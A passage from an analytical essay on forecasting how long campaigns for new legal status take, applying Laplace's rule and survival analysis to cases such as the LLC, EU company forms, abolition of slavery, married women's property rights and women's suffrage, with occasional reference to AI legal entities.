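If there has been no recognition, dividing the number of recognitions by the years waited gives a hazard rate of zero. That would make every first event impossible, so forecasters need another method. Under one common rule, the chance of recognition within the next t years, after T years without it, is t/(T+t). A campaign that has waited 20 years would have a 10/30 chance, or 33 per cent, of recognition in the next ten.

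The derivation builds on work by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that recognition has the same unknown chance, p, every year, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset (a uniform prior). Each year without recognition makes high values of p less plausible. After n such years, the average value of p is 1/(n+2), so the chance of another year without recognition is (n+1)/(n+2). If that year also passes without recognition, the chance for the next is (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. Multiplying m of these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of m more years without recognition is (n+1)/(n+m+1).

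This answer depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the decade counts as a single trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is one in three. If it counts as ten yearly trials, the chance is 10/21, or 48 per cent. They solve this by dividing time into ever smaller slices. After T years without an earthquake, with k slices to a year, the chance of none in the next t years is (kT+1)/(kT+kt+1). As k grows, the ones become negligible and the fraction approaches T/(T+t). The chance of at least one earthquake is therefore t/(T+t), which is 50 per cent for the next decade.

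Under this rule, a campaign has an even chance of taking at least as long again as it has already taken. The implied chance of recognition per year is roughly 1/T, so it falls as the wait goes on. The underlying rate is still constant, but a longer wait is evidence that the rate is low. For the two unfinished campaigns in the invented data, the rule gives a 25 per cent chance of recognition in the next decade after 30 years of waiting, and 14 per cent after 60. The constant hazard estimate was 17 per cent for both, because it pools data from all the campaigns and applies the same rate to each, however long it has waited.

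The uniform prior is the most damaging assumption. It treats very fast rates as just as plausible as slow ones, which gives young campaigns implausibly good odds. A campaign that has waited one year gets a 50 per cent chance of recognition within the next year and a 90 per cent chance within the next nine. Sevilla and Erdil therefore advise against using the rule when the time already waited (T) is much shorter than the forecast period (t).

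Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, faced this problem when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. AI research began in 1956 and had not produced AGI after 64 years, so Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance of it by 2036. Davidson objected that the rule implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. He used past technologies to choose a more believable figure, 1 in 300, which lowered the forecast to 4 per cent. Accounting for growth in research effort and computing power raised his central estimate to 8 per cent. AI has since advanced so quickly that even 20 per cent now looks low, which nobody could have inferred from the number of years without AGI.

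The rule also assumes that recognition will eventually come, since t/(T+t) approaches 1 as t grows. Davidson set aside 10 to 20 per cent for the possibility that AGI can never be built. A forecaster who now sees a 20 per cent chance that a given status will never arrive should cut the rule's 25 per cent forecast to 20 per cent.

Forecasts based only on the length of the wait so far can be absurd. In an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Laplace's rule gives a ten-year-old child an 11/12 chance of surviving another year and an 80-year-old man a higher chance, 81/82. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used a mathematically equivalent formula to predict how long things last. He saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and gave it a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell after 20. In *Predicting Future Duration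 from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves objected that the formula gives a woman turning 50 a one in three chance of living past 150. He showed that it makes sense only if one knows of no timescale that governs the thing in question, and pointed out that human institutions have one, since their loyalists and managers change over a generation of about 30 years.

Legal campaigns have timescales too, since parliaments sit for a few years at a time and one generation of voters replaces another over several decades. The rule is probably most useful as a starting point when a campaign has already run for a few decades and the forecast looks no further ahead than that. Even then, the result depends heavily on the start date. If the first published argument appeared 60 years ago and the first bill 10 years ago, the chance of recognition in the next decade is 14 per cent counting from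 the argument and 50 per cent counting from the bill.

### Famous successes, copied laws and small numbers

Even a careful formula gives misleading results if the cases are badly chosen. Bloomberg's six reforms were interesting to chart because they had all made striking progress. Such a chart cannot show how often reforms make that much progress, so it gives animal advocates little reason for encouragement, although Faunalytics' *Animal Protection and the Pace of Social Change* suggested that they could be "energized" by the results. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons from the British Antislavery Movement*, chose their case partly because it was among the first modern campaigns for social justice to succeed. That makes sense for studying how movements win, but a list of cases chosen that way would make success look close to certain. Davidson acknowledged the same limitation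 in a discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. He wrote that even some of the best examples of quick technological progress had taken more than 50 years on average, and that the list "omits the many failed projects".

A lag measured to the first recognition also doesn't account for later reversals. The United States has reversed two of Bloomberg's six reforms. It repealed Prohibition in 1933, and its Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion in 2022.

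The opposite error is to collect whatever campaigns are running today. A fifty-year campaign is ten times as likely as a five-year one to be under way on a random date, so a list of current campaigns contains too many slow ones. Caves derives the general result that finding something in progress, without knowing its age, should raise one's estimate of its total duration. The best protection against both errors is to fix a rule for inclusion before looking at outcomes, such as including every kind of entity for which somebody has filed a bill or a lawsuit. Failed campaigns leave fewer records, however, so even that list will probably miss some.

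Countries also copy one another, whereas Kaplan–Meier treats each case as independent. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* analysed women's suffrage in 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and found that national politics mattered less as the twentieth century went on, while international influences mattered more. If one country invents a legal status and thirty others copy it, a dataset with a row for each country contains 31 recognitions but far fewer than 31 independent tests of how long the idea takes to succeed. Tribou and Collins describe a similar pattern among American states, in which a few act first, a court ruling or a maturing campaign leads many others to act quickly, and federal law follows. Twenty-eight states began to allow same-sex marriage between 2013 and 2015, many of them because federal judges were applying the Supreme Court's 2013 reasoning. For forecasting a first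 recognition, it is better to count each kind of entity once and to time the spread of recognition separately.

Comparing many jurisdictions is more useful for explaining why some act before others. *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights* (Geddes and Lueck, 2001) used data from 1850 to 1920 and found that American states were more likely to expand married women's property rights if they were richer, were more urban, or had more girls and women with schooling. *How Movements Win* (McCammon, Campbell and colleagues) studied state campaigns for women's suffrage from 1866 to 1919. Women won significant voting rights in 29 states before the federal amendment. Both studies cover periods that begin after advocacy had started, so neither can measure the time from the first argument to the first law.

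Counting each kind of entity once leaves very few cases. In the invented example, the estimate that 30 per cent of campaigns remain unrecognised after 40 years has a standard error of about 24 percentage points, so a rough 95 per cent interval runs from zero to 77 per cent. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* suggests cutting off a Kaplan–Meier curve once fewer than five patients remain under observation. By that standard, the curve for these five campaigns would end at year 10.

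## How long did new business entities take?

Some of the shortest lags on record are for new kinds of company. The first statute creating the American limited liability company (LLC) passed less than two years after the first bill. But it took another 19 years for every state to adopt the LLC, and a company form for doing business across the European Union took 31 years to become law.

All of these cases followed the instrumental route. Baeyaert's *Beyond Personhood* traces legal personhood from Roman law to environmental entities and concludes that new legal persons were often created to meet practical needs of governance, rather than because anyone believed they had moral agency.

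### Charters, one at a time

The early trading companies received their legal status individually. In September 1599, London merchants began raising money for a voyage to Asia, and by the end of 1600 they had a royal charter for the East India Company. In the Dutch Republic, rival companies had been sending ships to Asia since 1595. In 1602 the national assembly merged them into the Dutch East India Company and gave it a monopoly on the trade and the power to build forts and make treaties.

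An English charter already made a company a legal person separate from its members (Black 2016). By the end of the seventeenth century, courts accepted that members did not personally owe the company's debts. Members seem to have placed little value on this protection, possibly because many charters let the company demand more money from them anyway.

Each charter recognised only one company, so the wait for a charter mostly reflects how long well-connected people needed to win a favour from a ruler. Ordinary people took much longer to gain the right to form a company.

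### From favour to right in Britain

In the 1820s, British investors who wanted to incorporate could seek a private Act of Parliament or, from 1825, petition the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce. In *Wealth Makes Worship*, a history of British attitudes to companies, Taylor (2002) found that the Board received thirty applications for privileges between 1825 and 1834 and granted eight. Without an Act or a grant, a business with hundreds of shareholders was legally a large partnership, which made it very hard for the business to sue or be sued.

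The Board was reluctant to grant even the power to sue and be sued. In 1837 it agreed to give the Union Plate Glass Company of Manchester that power, because the £180,000 the company planned to raise was more than individuals would invest. The Board insisted that shareholders pay in half of it first. When the company asked to start with £24,700, the Board replied that a business able to run on so little should be left to individuals.

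In the same year, the barrister Henry Bellenden Ker reported to the government on partnership law. He proposed that any partnership above a certain size, between ten and fifteen members, should register its deed and gain the right to sue and be sued, without needing officials to approve its business. He had also asked nineteen bankers, lawyers and merchants about limited liability, which caps what an investor can lose. Most opposed it, so he left it out of his proposal. The government then rejected registration as of right and only revised its procedure for granting privileges.

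The UK Parliament introduced incorporation by registration in 1844, seven years after Ker's report, but shareholders remained liable for their company's debts. The *Limited Liability Act* of 14 August 1855 let members of most newly formed joint-stock companies limit that liability, but it excluded insurers and required at least 25 shareholders. According to Hansard, the minister Robert Lowe was introducing further company legislation by 1 February 1856, and the resulting Act cut the minimum to seven.

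Oxford Law Blogs (2020) notes that people at the time saw that even small partnerships could now incorporate. The courts took much longer to settle how small a company could be. In November 1896, in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, the House of Lords upheld a company whose only shareholders were the bootmaker Aron Salomon and his immediate family.

Taylor argues against seeing this history as the slow acceptance of an economic necessity. Until the last quarter of the nineteenth century, about 90 per cent of British firms were family partnerships, so the economy could evidently grow without many companies. Opponents of incorporation included liberals and free-traders who thought privileged companies would compete unfairly with private businesses. A forecaster in 1837 would have had good reason to doubt that general incorporation was coming.

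The lag again depends on the start date. Registration came seven years after Ker's report, but ten years after an 1834 article in which Arthur Symonds argued that the powers granted by charter "ought to be a matter of common right". The historian Bishop Hunt began the story with the Bubble Act of 1720, which restricted unchartered companies. Counting from then would make the lag 124 years, but the Act imposed the restriction rather than starting a campaign to remove it.

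Ker was originally asked to investigate limited partnerships, in which some partners risk only what they put in. Parliament did not create that form until 1907, 70 years after his report, although limited companies had taken only 18 years and the commercial argument for them was similar. According to Oxford Law Blogs, partnership bills accompanied the company bills of 1855 and 1856 but lapsed after supporters of partnership reform objected to their publicity requirements.

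### Constitutional rights came later

American companies could already own property and go to court when they began to win rights under the US Constitution, one lawsuit at a time.

In the first major case, Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, the bank refused to pay, and state officials seized about $2,000 in silver. The bank wanted to sue in federal court, which the Constitution opens to disputes between citizens of different states. In *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but let the bank sue because its members were citizens of another state. The Supreme Court did not treat a corporation itself as a citizen for this purpose until 1844.

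New Hampshire tried to take control of Dartmouth College, which held a royal charter from 1769. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court ruled that the charter was a contract and that the Constitution barred the state from impairing it. The ruling protected corporate charters, but states soon limited its effect by reserving the power to amend any charters they granted in future.

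The safer date for when American corporations became persons is 1888, when the Supreme Court stated in an opinion that they were covered by the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, which guarantees equal protection to every "person". The date often given is 1886, from *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, in which the railway argued that a Californian tax denied it equal protection. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices all thought the guarantee covered corporations and did not want to hear argument about it. The court reporter printed this remark above the opinion, but the opinion decided the case on a different ground.

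These dates do not show how long companies waited for legal personality, because each company in court already had it. Corporations also did not receive all rights together. In 1869 the Court refused to give them the constitutional privileges of citizens, and in 1906 it denied them the right against self-incrimination. Newer kinds of entity do not automatically get every right that corporations have, either. When an LLC sues in federal court, judges still look at the citizenship of its members, much as Marshall did for the bank.

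### The limited liability company

In the early 1970s, a corporation protected American investors from its debts, but the federal government usually taxed its profits twice, once when the company earned them and again when shareholders received them. Partners paid tax only once and could deduct the firm's losses from their other income, but at least one of them was liable for its debts.

Hamill (1998), in *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company*, traced how a third option emerged, using unpublished letters and first-hand knowledge from four years as a government tax lawyer. The Hamilton Brothers Oil Company of Denver wanted both advantages for investors in its risky drilling ventures and had been getting them from a Panamanian form called the *limitada*. But the *limitada* was hard to administer, and it was uncertain whether American courts would respect its protection against debts.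 Frank Burke, one of the company's advisers, therefore drafted an American equivalent.

Alaska's legislature received the LLC bill on 8 April 1975. It failed that year and again in 1976, after passing the state Senate by 14 votes to 4. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act relating to limited liability companies* (1976) would have made the LLC a level 4 entity with at least two members and a maximum life of 40 years.

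Accounts differ on why the bill failed. Bishop, in *Through the looking glass*, writes that Alaska rejected it because of doubts about how LLCs would be taxed. Hamill attributes the failure to politics unrelated to the proposal, and cites a participant's letter saying the bill was still in committee when the session ended. The text of the bill fits Hamill's account somewhat better, since an amended version went to the House Rules Committee as late as 25 May 1976.

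The company's advisers took the same bill to Wyoming, which enacted it on 4 March 1977, apparently without a struggle. Hamill credits their persistence, the lack of organised opposition, and a small, approachable legislature. The advisers also needed only one state to agree.

Wyoming created the LLC, but the federal government decided how it would be taxed. The company asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a ruling in May 1977. More than three years later, in November 1980, the IRS agreed to tax the company's own LLC as a partnership, but at about the same time it proposed a rule that would tax all LLCs as corporations. Equipment-leasing firms and companies with foreign ventures, which also stood to lose from the rule, objected strongly. The IRS withdrew the proposal in early 1983 and spent more than five years studying the question.

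Florida passed an LLC law in 1982, presumably to attract capital, but no other state followed while the IRS was studying how to tax LLCs. Fewer than a hundred businesses became LLCs. On 2 September 1988, the IRS ruled that a Wyoming LLC could be taxed as a partnership.

| Year | New LLC laws | Total, including Washington, DC | New LLCs formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1 | 1 | Very few |
| 1982 | 1 | 2 | Very few |
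| 1990 | 2 | 4 | Not given |
| 1991 | 4 | 8 | 1,700 |
| 1992 | 10 | 18 | 7,000 |
| 1993 | 18 | 36 | 23,000 |
| 1994 | 12 | 48 | 64,000 |
| 1995 | 1 | 49 | 115,000 |
| 1996 | 2 | 51 | Not given |

Hamill's figures show that forecasts assuming a constant hazard rate can be badly wrong. Between Wyoming's law and the 1988 ruling, only one of the other fifty jurisdictions adopted an LLC law, a rate of roughly 0.2 per cent a year over about 570 jurisdiction-years. A forecaster projecting that rate from 1987 would have expected about one more law in the next decade, but 49 were adopted. In 1993 alone, 18 of the 33 jurisdictions still without a law adopted one, a rate of 55 per cent.

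After the tax ruling removed the main obstacle, no state passed an LLC law until 1990. The ruling had approved an LLC whose members could not sell their full stakes without everyone's consent, which made the form unsuitable for large ventures. Lawyers from the American Bar Association spent the next few years pressing the IRS for looser conditions, while IRS staff informally helped states draft their laws. The IRS dropped the conditions at the end of 1996.

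Demand for the LLC had also changed. The oil company's investors had wanted to deduct losses, but a 1986 federal tax reform ended that benefit for most investors. The same reform made corporations more expensive for profitable businesses, and those businesses became the LLC's new supporters. The LLC succeeded largely for a reason its inventors had not had in mind. By 2017, nearly 2.7 million LLCs were filing federal tax returns, according to *Some Musings as LLCs Approach the Fifty-Year Milestone* (Hamill, 2021).

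The length of the lag depends on which endpoint is used. Counting from the first bill, the first adoption took two years, adoption by most states took 18, and adoption by every state took 21. Alaska, which had the first chance to adopt the form, did so in 1994, after 19 years. The form had foreign antecedents, so even the two-year lag measures only how long one country took to adopt an existing idea.

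### Variations on existing companies

A benefit corporation is an ordinary corporation whose directors must consider its effects on society and the environment as well as its shareholders' returns. B Lab, the non-profit that promoted the idea, began in 2006. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation statute in 2010, and about half of US states had one by the end of 2014.

Legislators moved almost as fast for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold money and vote through software running on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Programmers were describing DAOs by 2013. Members of an unregistered DAO risked a court treating it as a partnership and holding each of them liable for its debts. Vermont created a blockchain-based LLC in 2018, and in 2021 Wyoming passed a law that allowed DAOs to be "algorithmically managed". A few other states have since passed DAO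 laws.

These lags of four and five years are short partly because legislators had little to invent. A benefit corporation is a kind of corporation and a blockchain-based LLC is a kind of LLC, so both would have been legal persons without the new statutes. They are good precedents for proposals to change who runs a company or what its managers must consider, but weak precedents for proposals to make something other than a company a legal person.

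### Forms that failed

Supporters of new entities tend to cite the ones that succeeded. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for Delaware's AIC, which Nay's company is helping to develop. They write that the modern corporation, the public benefit corporation and the series LLC (an LLC divided into separate compartments) were all contested at first and then widely adopted. Examples from the European Union are less encouraging.

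In 1970 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, formally proposed a European Company that could operate across member states. Governments argued for decades, especially over whether workers should have seats on its board, before adopting it in 2001. Businesses have made little use of it. As De Brauw (2026) explains, only existing companies can create one, and it needs at least €120,000 in capital, which rules it out for most start-ups.

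The Commission proposed a European Private Company for smaller firms in 2008. According to worker-participation.eu, the plan was controversial from the start, and when it failed, supporters of workers' rights to a say in management were still worried about a possible successor. The Commission withdrew the proposal as obsolete in May 2014, according to the European Parliament's *Company law*.

By then the Commission had already proposed a more modest successor, the SUP (*Societas Unius Personae*), which would have harmonised national rules for companies with one owner. EUR-Lex's *Procedure 2014/0120/COD* (2014) dates the proposal to 9 April 2014 and its withdrawal to 4 July 2018, and records no discussion among governments after May 2015.

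The European Parliament's *28th regime corporate legal framework* (2026) describes the latest attempt to create an EU-wide company, EU Inc., which the Commission proposed on 18 March 2026, particularly for start-ups. Member governments agreed their negotiating position on 23 October, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026). Their position kept online registration within two days for at most €100, but left out a central register that start-up advocates consider essential, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). EU Inc. was still a proposal at that point, although the Commission had asked for a political agreement by the end of 2026.

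It seems more accurate to count EU Inc. as a continuation of the 2008 proposal than as a new idea. If it succeeds, a dataset that counts it this way will show a lag of at least 18 years instead of a year or two.

Much of the contrast with the LLC comes from who had to agree. When Hamilton Brothers failed in Alaska, it could try Wyoming. Supporters of a company form for the whole EU can't start with one member state, so they must win general adoption before they have a working example to show.

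### The lags compared

The table gives eight cases and treats proposals that the Commission withdrew as still awaiting adoption. The median time to first adoption, estimated with the Kaplan–Meier method, is seven years. Excluding the two unfinished cases lowers it only to six. The range is more informative than either median, since two cases took less than five years and four have taken more than ten.

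Even this list probably makes the instrumental route look more successful than it is, because it leaves out failed attempts that have been forgotten. Alaska's failed bill would be among them if Wyoming had not passed the same text. The cases also differ in kind. Only British registration (seven years), the LLC (two years) and the European Company (31 years) created a new general way of becoming a legal person.

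| Form | Clock starts | First adoption | Lag to first adoption | General adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by registration, Britain | Ker's report, 1837 | 1844 | 7 years | Same year, by national law |
| General limited liability, Britain | Ker's report, 1837 | 1855 | 18 years | Same year, by national law |
| European Company | Commission proposal, 1970 | 2001 | 31 years | Same year, by EU law, but little used |
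| LLC, United States | Alaska bill, 1975 | Wyoming, 1977 | 2 years | Most states after 18 years, all after 21 |
| Benefit corporation, United States | B Lab founded, 2006 | Maryland, 2010 | 4 years | About half the states after 8 years |
| Blockchain-based LLC, United States | First descriptions of DAOs, 2013 | Vermont, 2018 | 5 years | Not yet, after 13 years |
| European Private Company, later EU Inc. | Commission proposal, 2008 | None | 18+ years | None |
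| SUP | Commission proposal, 2014 | None | 12+ years | None |

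## How long did enslaved people and women take?

British campaigners founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787, and 46 years later Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the empire. In the United States, abolition took 90 years from the founding of the first antislavery society. American women waited 72 years for a constitutional right to vote. The European Company, the slowest business form to win legal recognition, took 31 years.

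The law wronged enslaved people and women by denying them a status they had always been owed as human beings. A forecaster can learn from their campaigns how fast legislatures move when powerful people resist a change. The comparison is only about speed and does not imply that AI systems are morally equivalent to these groups. Chesterman calls the analogy between emancipation and the recognition of machines "powerful but perilous", because equating AI with oppressed humans risks trivialising the achievement of human rights.

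### Abolition in Britain

According to UK Parliament's *1807 abolition of the slave trade*, the founders of the 1787 committee, including Thomas Clarkson and Granville Sharp, began with the trade in enslaved people because they saw ending it as the first step towards ending slavery. Baker (2024), in *1833 Slavery Abolition Act*, calls this a deliberate tactic. The West India Interest, the planters' lobby in Parliament, treated any attack on slavery as an attack on property.

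Even abolishing the slave trade, the smaller aim, took 20 years. William Wilberforce first moved for it in May 1789. When he called for immediate abolition in 1792, the home secretary inserted the word "gradually" into his motion (Mullen 2021, *Henry Dundas*). Wilberforce then lost by eight votes in 1793 and by four in 1796 (University of Innsbruck, chronology in *English Literature and Slavery 1772-1834*). The defeat of a bill in 1805 was the eleventh failure in 15 years, but in 1807 the Commons voted for abolition by 283 to 16 (UK Parliament, *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*).

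After eleven failures, Laplace's rule would have given the next bill a 1 in 13 chance of passing. The rule doesn't account for how close the votes were, and the narrow defeats of the 1790s were a good reason for a higher estimate.

The 1807 act is at level 2 on the scale of legal status. It forbade British subjects to buy, transport or sell enslaved people, but it gave no new rights to the roughly 700,000 Africans still enslaved in the British West Indies when it took effect. Abolitionists had expected enslaved people's conditions to improve. By 1823 it was clear they had not, and the campaign resumed, this time against slavery itself. Its leader in the Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, predicted that slavery would end, "though not speedily".

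Abolition took another ten years. Around 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters in 1831–32, and more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won seats at the 1832 election. The Slavery Abolition Act became law on 28 August 1833. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, equal to 40 per cent of government spending that year, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

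When the act took effect in August 1834, it freed only children under six. Everyone else became an "apprentice", who had to work unpaid for a former owner for up to six years. Apprentices had some legal rights. According to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, employers could not split up families or remove workers from the colony, and an apprentice could buy release against the employer's will. Apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838, so full emancipation took 51 years. The scheme did not cover territories under the East India Company.

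### Abolition in the United States

The American start date is harder to choose. In 1775 a group of mostly Quaker men in Philadelphia founded what became the Pennsylvania Abolition Society. Newman, in *The PAS and American Abolitionism*, credits it with the Western world's first organised opposition to slavery, but its original purpose was to help legally free people who were being held as slaves. The society added abolition to its name only when it regrouped in 1784, after the War of Independence. Pennsylvania had already passed a gradual abolition act in 1780, so counting the campaign only from when the society explicitly aimed at abolition would put the first success before the start.

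Others might count from 1688, when four German Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slaveholding by fellow Quakers. Their local meeting thought the matter too serious to decide and passed it to a regional meeting, which did the same. The Yearly Meeting then voted to take no stand, according to the National Park Service's *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*.

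The lag is 177 years if counted from that petition, but the petition was a handwritten appeal to a religious body, not to a legislature. If the count should start from the first published argument, the critiques that the Quakers Ralph Sandiford and Benjamin Lay wrote in the 1720s and 1730s are better candidates, and they give a lag of roughly 135 years. The 90-year figure counts from 1775, the start of the first organised campaign if that term is read loosely.

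Pennsylvania's 1780 act promised freedom at age 28 to children born in the state from then on. It freed nobody immediately, and the first of these children would have become free in 1808. Some owners sold people before their freedom date. Most other Northern states also adopted gradual emancipation laws, the last being New Jersey in 1804. The last enslaved people in New York became free on 4 July 1827.

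None of this freed anyone in the South. Congress shelved the Pennsylvania society's 1790 petition after Georgians and South Carolinians attacked it as a threat to the Union. By 1860, 4 million Black Americans were enslaved and 400,000 were free (Althoff and Reichardt, 2024, *Jim Crow and Black Economic Progress after Slavery*). A dataset could correctly record that American antislavery campaigners won their first emancipation statute after five years, but that figure would badly understate how long the typical enslaved person waited.

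National abolition came only with the Civil War. The Senate approved the Thirteenth Amendment in April 1864, but the House did not. After President Lincoln pushed for it, the House passed it by 119 votes to 56 in January 1865, according to the US National Archives' *13th Amendment to the U.S. Constitution*. Enough states had ratified it by 6 December that year. The amendment still permits slavery and forced labour as a punishment for crime.

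### Rights on paper after 1865

Fifteen days after the Thirteenth Amendment was ratified, Louisiana's governor approved one of the state's Black Codes. Southern legislatures passed these laws to keep Black people subordinate, and Northerners saw them as slavery in disguise, according to Sage American History's *Louisiana & Mississippi Black Codes*.

For a time, formal rights did change people's lives. The Union Army occupied the South until 1877, and Black men voted in large numbers and held public office. After the army left, Southern states built the Jim Crow system. They segregated schools and transport, restricted voting, and used vagrancy laws to make it a crime for Black people to be out of work.

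Legal recognition of a right can have little practical effect, as it did for Black voters in Louisiana. From 1870 the US Constitution barred states from denying the vote on grounds of race, so Louisiana used rules that did not mention race. Its 1898 constitution imposed a poll tax and a literacy test with no fixed standard, which left local officials to decide who passed. A "grandfather clause" exempted men whose father or grandfather had been a registered voter in 1867, when formerly enslaved people in the state could not vote.

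Louisiana had 130,344 registered Black voters in 1897. Laws it passed ahead of its constitutional convention cut the number to 12,902 in 1898, and it fell to 5,320 by 1900 and 598 in 1922, according to 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*. Black citizens sued repeatedly, but the Supreme Court did not strike down the grandfather clause until 1915, when few Black voters were still registered.

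Althoff and Reichardt measured some of the economic damage by tracing Black families through census records from 1850 to 1940. They compared families freed just on either side of a state border, to separate the effect of state laws from that of climate or the local economy. By 1940, families freed in Louisiana had 1.2 fewer years of education than those freed a few miles away in Texas. Such gaps appeared only from around 1880, when Jim Crow began, and were larger where the two states' regimes differed more. Since Texas also had Jim Crow laws, the comparison measures only the extra harm of living under Louisiana's harsher version.

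All these families had received the same legal status in 1865. If the end date is the civil rights legislation of the 1960s, which outlawed racial discrimination, the American lag is about 190 years instead of 90.

### Married women's property

Married women's campaigns for property rights were much quicker. In early nineteenth-century New York, a husband acquired the right to all his wife's property when they married, unless her family could afford to put it in a trust. In 1837 Thomas Herttell, a judge and member of the state Assembly, introduced a bill to let wives keep what they owned. Ernestine Rose, a recent immigrant from Poland, took a petition for it around New York City and found six women willing to sign.

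Herttell's bill never got out of the Assembly. In October 1846 a convention to rewrite the state constitution approved the same principle by 58 votes to 44. Three days later the convention reopened the question, and enough delegates changed their minds to defeat the proposal. One opponent, the lawyer Charles O'Conor, had warned that a wife with her own estate might compete with her husband in trade. In March 1848 the state Senate passed a similar bill by 28 to 1, as the judge Richard Dollinger recounts in Judicial Notice (2017). It became law on 7 April, 11 years after Herttell's bill.

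Many men stood to gain from the change. John Fine, who introduced the successful bill, had struggled to keep his wife's property separate from his own, and other supporters worried about their daughters. Wealthy families of Dutch descent wanted to keep their estates away from spendthrift sons-in-law. After the financial panics of 1837 and 1839, legislators in several states also wanted to protect a wife's inheritance from her husband's creditors. Mississippi acted in 1839, two years after Herttell's bill, and eighteen states had changed their property laws by 1848, according to Macmillan's *Seeking the American Promise*. Campaigners such as Rose argued that justice required the change, but the legislation owed much to the instrumental route.

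New York's 1848 act covered property that a woman brought to her marriage or received from others, but not her wages. In 1860 the state let wives keep what they earned outside the home, make contracts and sue in their own names. Money from taking in boarders or selling eggs still belonged to the husband.

England took somewhat longer. In the summer and autumn of 1855, campaigners circulated petitions about married women's property and earnings. In March 1856, Parliament received one signed by 3,000 women and others with more than 26,000 signatures between them, according to *Property of Married Women*, an 1858 article. Bažantová (2026), in *Argumenty příznivců a odpůrců návrhů zákona o majetku vdaných žen v Anglii*, also dates the first coordinated efforts to the mid-1850s.

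Parliament passed a limited act in 1870, which mainly protected wives' earnings, and a much broader one in 1882. The 1882 act let a married woman hold and dispose of all kinds of property as if she were single, without a trustee (Women's Legal Landmarks, *Married Women's Property Act 1882*, 2017). The lags were 15 and 27 years. In both New York and England, the more complete law came 12 years after the partial one.

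### The vote

In 1869 Mary Ann Müller published a pamphlet asking the men of New Zealand to give women the vote. Parliament did so 24 years later, in 1893, making New Zealand the first self-governing country in which women could vote in national elections. The Isle of Man had already let some women vote for its own legislature since 1881.

British women organised a mass petition for the vote in 1866, which John Stuart Mill presented to the Commons. They waited 52 years for the parliamentary vote, and the 1918 act still excluded younger and poorer women. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, explains that conservative parties that could not block reform often insisted on limits that would admit mainly their likely supporters. British women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, 62 years after the petition.

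In the United States, the usual start date for the women's suffrage movement is the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in July 1848. The Nineteenth Amendment took effect 72 years later, when only one of the roughly 260 women who had attended was still alive, according to the New York State Assembly's *19th Amendment Ratified*. Some historians of African American women's politics think 1848 is about a decade too late, which would lengthen the lag to about 82 years. The first lasting success came in 1869, when the Territory of Wyoming gave women the vote.

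New Jersey further complicates the American dates, because some women there voted after the Revolution until the state legislature took the right away in 1807. *Female Suffrage in New Jersey* attributes the repeal mostly to a shift in the balance of power within the state, and less to a corrupt local referendum others blame. Some American women had therefore won and lost the vote four decades before most people date the start of the campaign.

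In 1848 Switzerland became the first country to give all men a lasting right to vote, but women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Swiss women were publicly demanding the vote by the 1880s, so the lag was about 85 years. Swiss men rejected women's suffrage by about two to one in a 1959 referendum, though the first cantons let women vote in cantonal elections that same year. The last canton did so in 1990.

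### How the vote spread between countries

Almost no women could vote in national elections in 1880. By 1930 more than thirty countries let them vote on the same terms as men, and since 1950 every new constitution that has given men the vote has also given it to women, according to Teele.

The sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan tried to explain this acceleration in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, their study of 133 countries. They found that international influences grew as domestic ones weakened, and concluded that votes for women had become a taken-for-granted part of being a nation-state. On this view, a government drafting a constitution in 1960 gave women the vote because that was standard by then, whether or not its own citizens had campaigned for it.

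A later study, Paxton, Hughes and Green's *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, covered more than 150 countries. It used event-history analysis, which estimates how changing conditions raise or lower the hazard rate. The events were a country giving women the vote, first having a woman in parliament, and reaching 10, 20 and 30 per cent women in its legislature. Growing international pressure helped to explain women's gains.

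"International influence" can mean very different things, though. Teele sorted countries by how women gained the vote. In 28 per cent, a colonial ruler or occupying power imposed women's suffrage, and in another 15 per cent, men and women first gained the vote together. In about 44 per cent, women gained the vote after at least some men already had it. The remaining 14 per cent were hybrids, often countries returning to democracy. An occupier's decree is weak evidence that governments find their neighbours' example persuasive. The 44 per cent seem the best guide to how long an established legislature will resist, and they include all the slow cases described above.

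International pressure also did not guarantee that a country would include everyone. Australia let Indigenous women vote in 1962, six decades after other women, according to the Pew Research Center. Canada widened women's suffrage in 1918 but excluded Indigenous people until 1960. In South Africa, white women won the vote in 1930 and Black women in 1993. A table of national suffrage dates would normally show only the earlier year for each country.

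### Partial and fuller recognition

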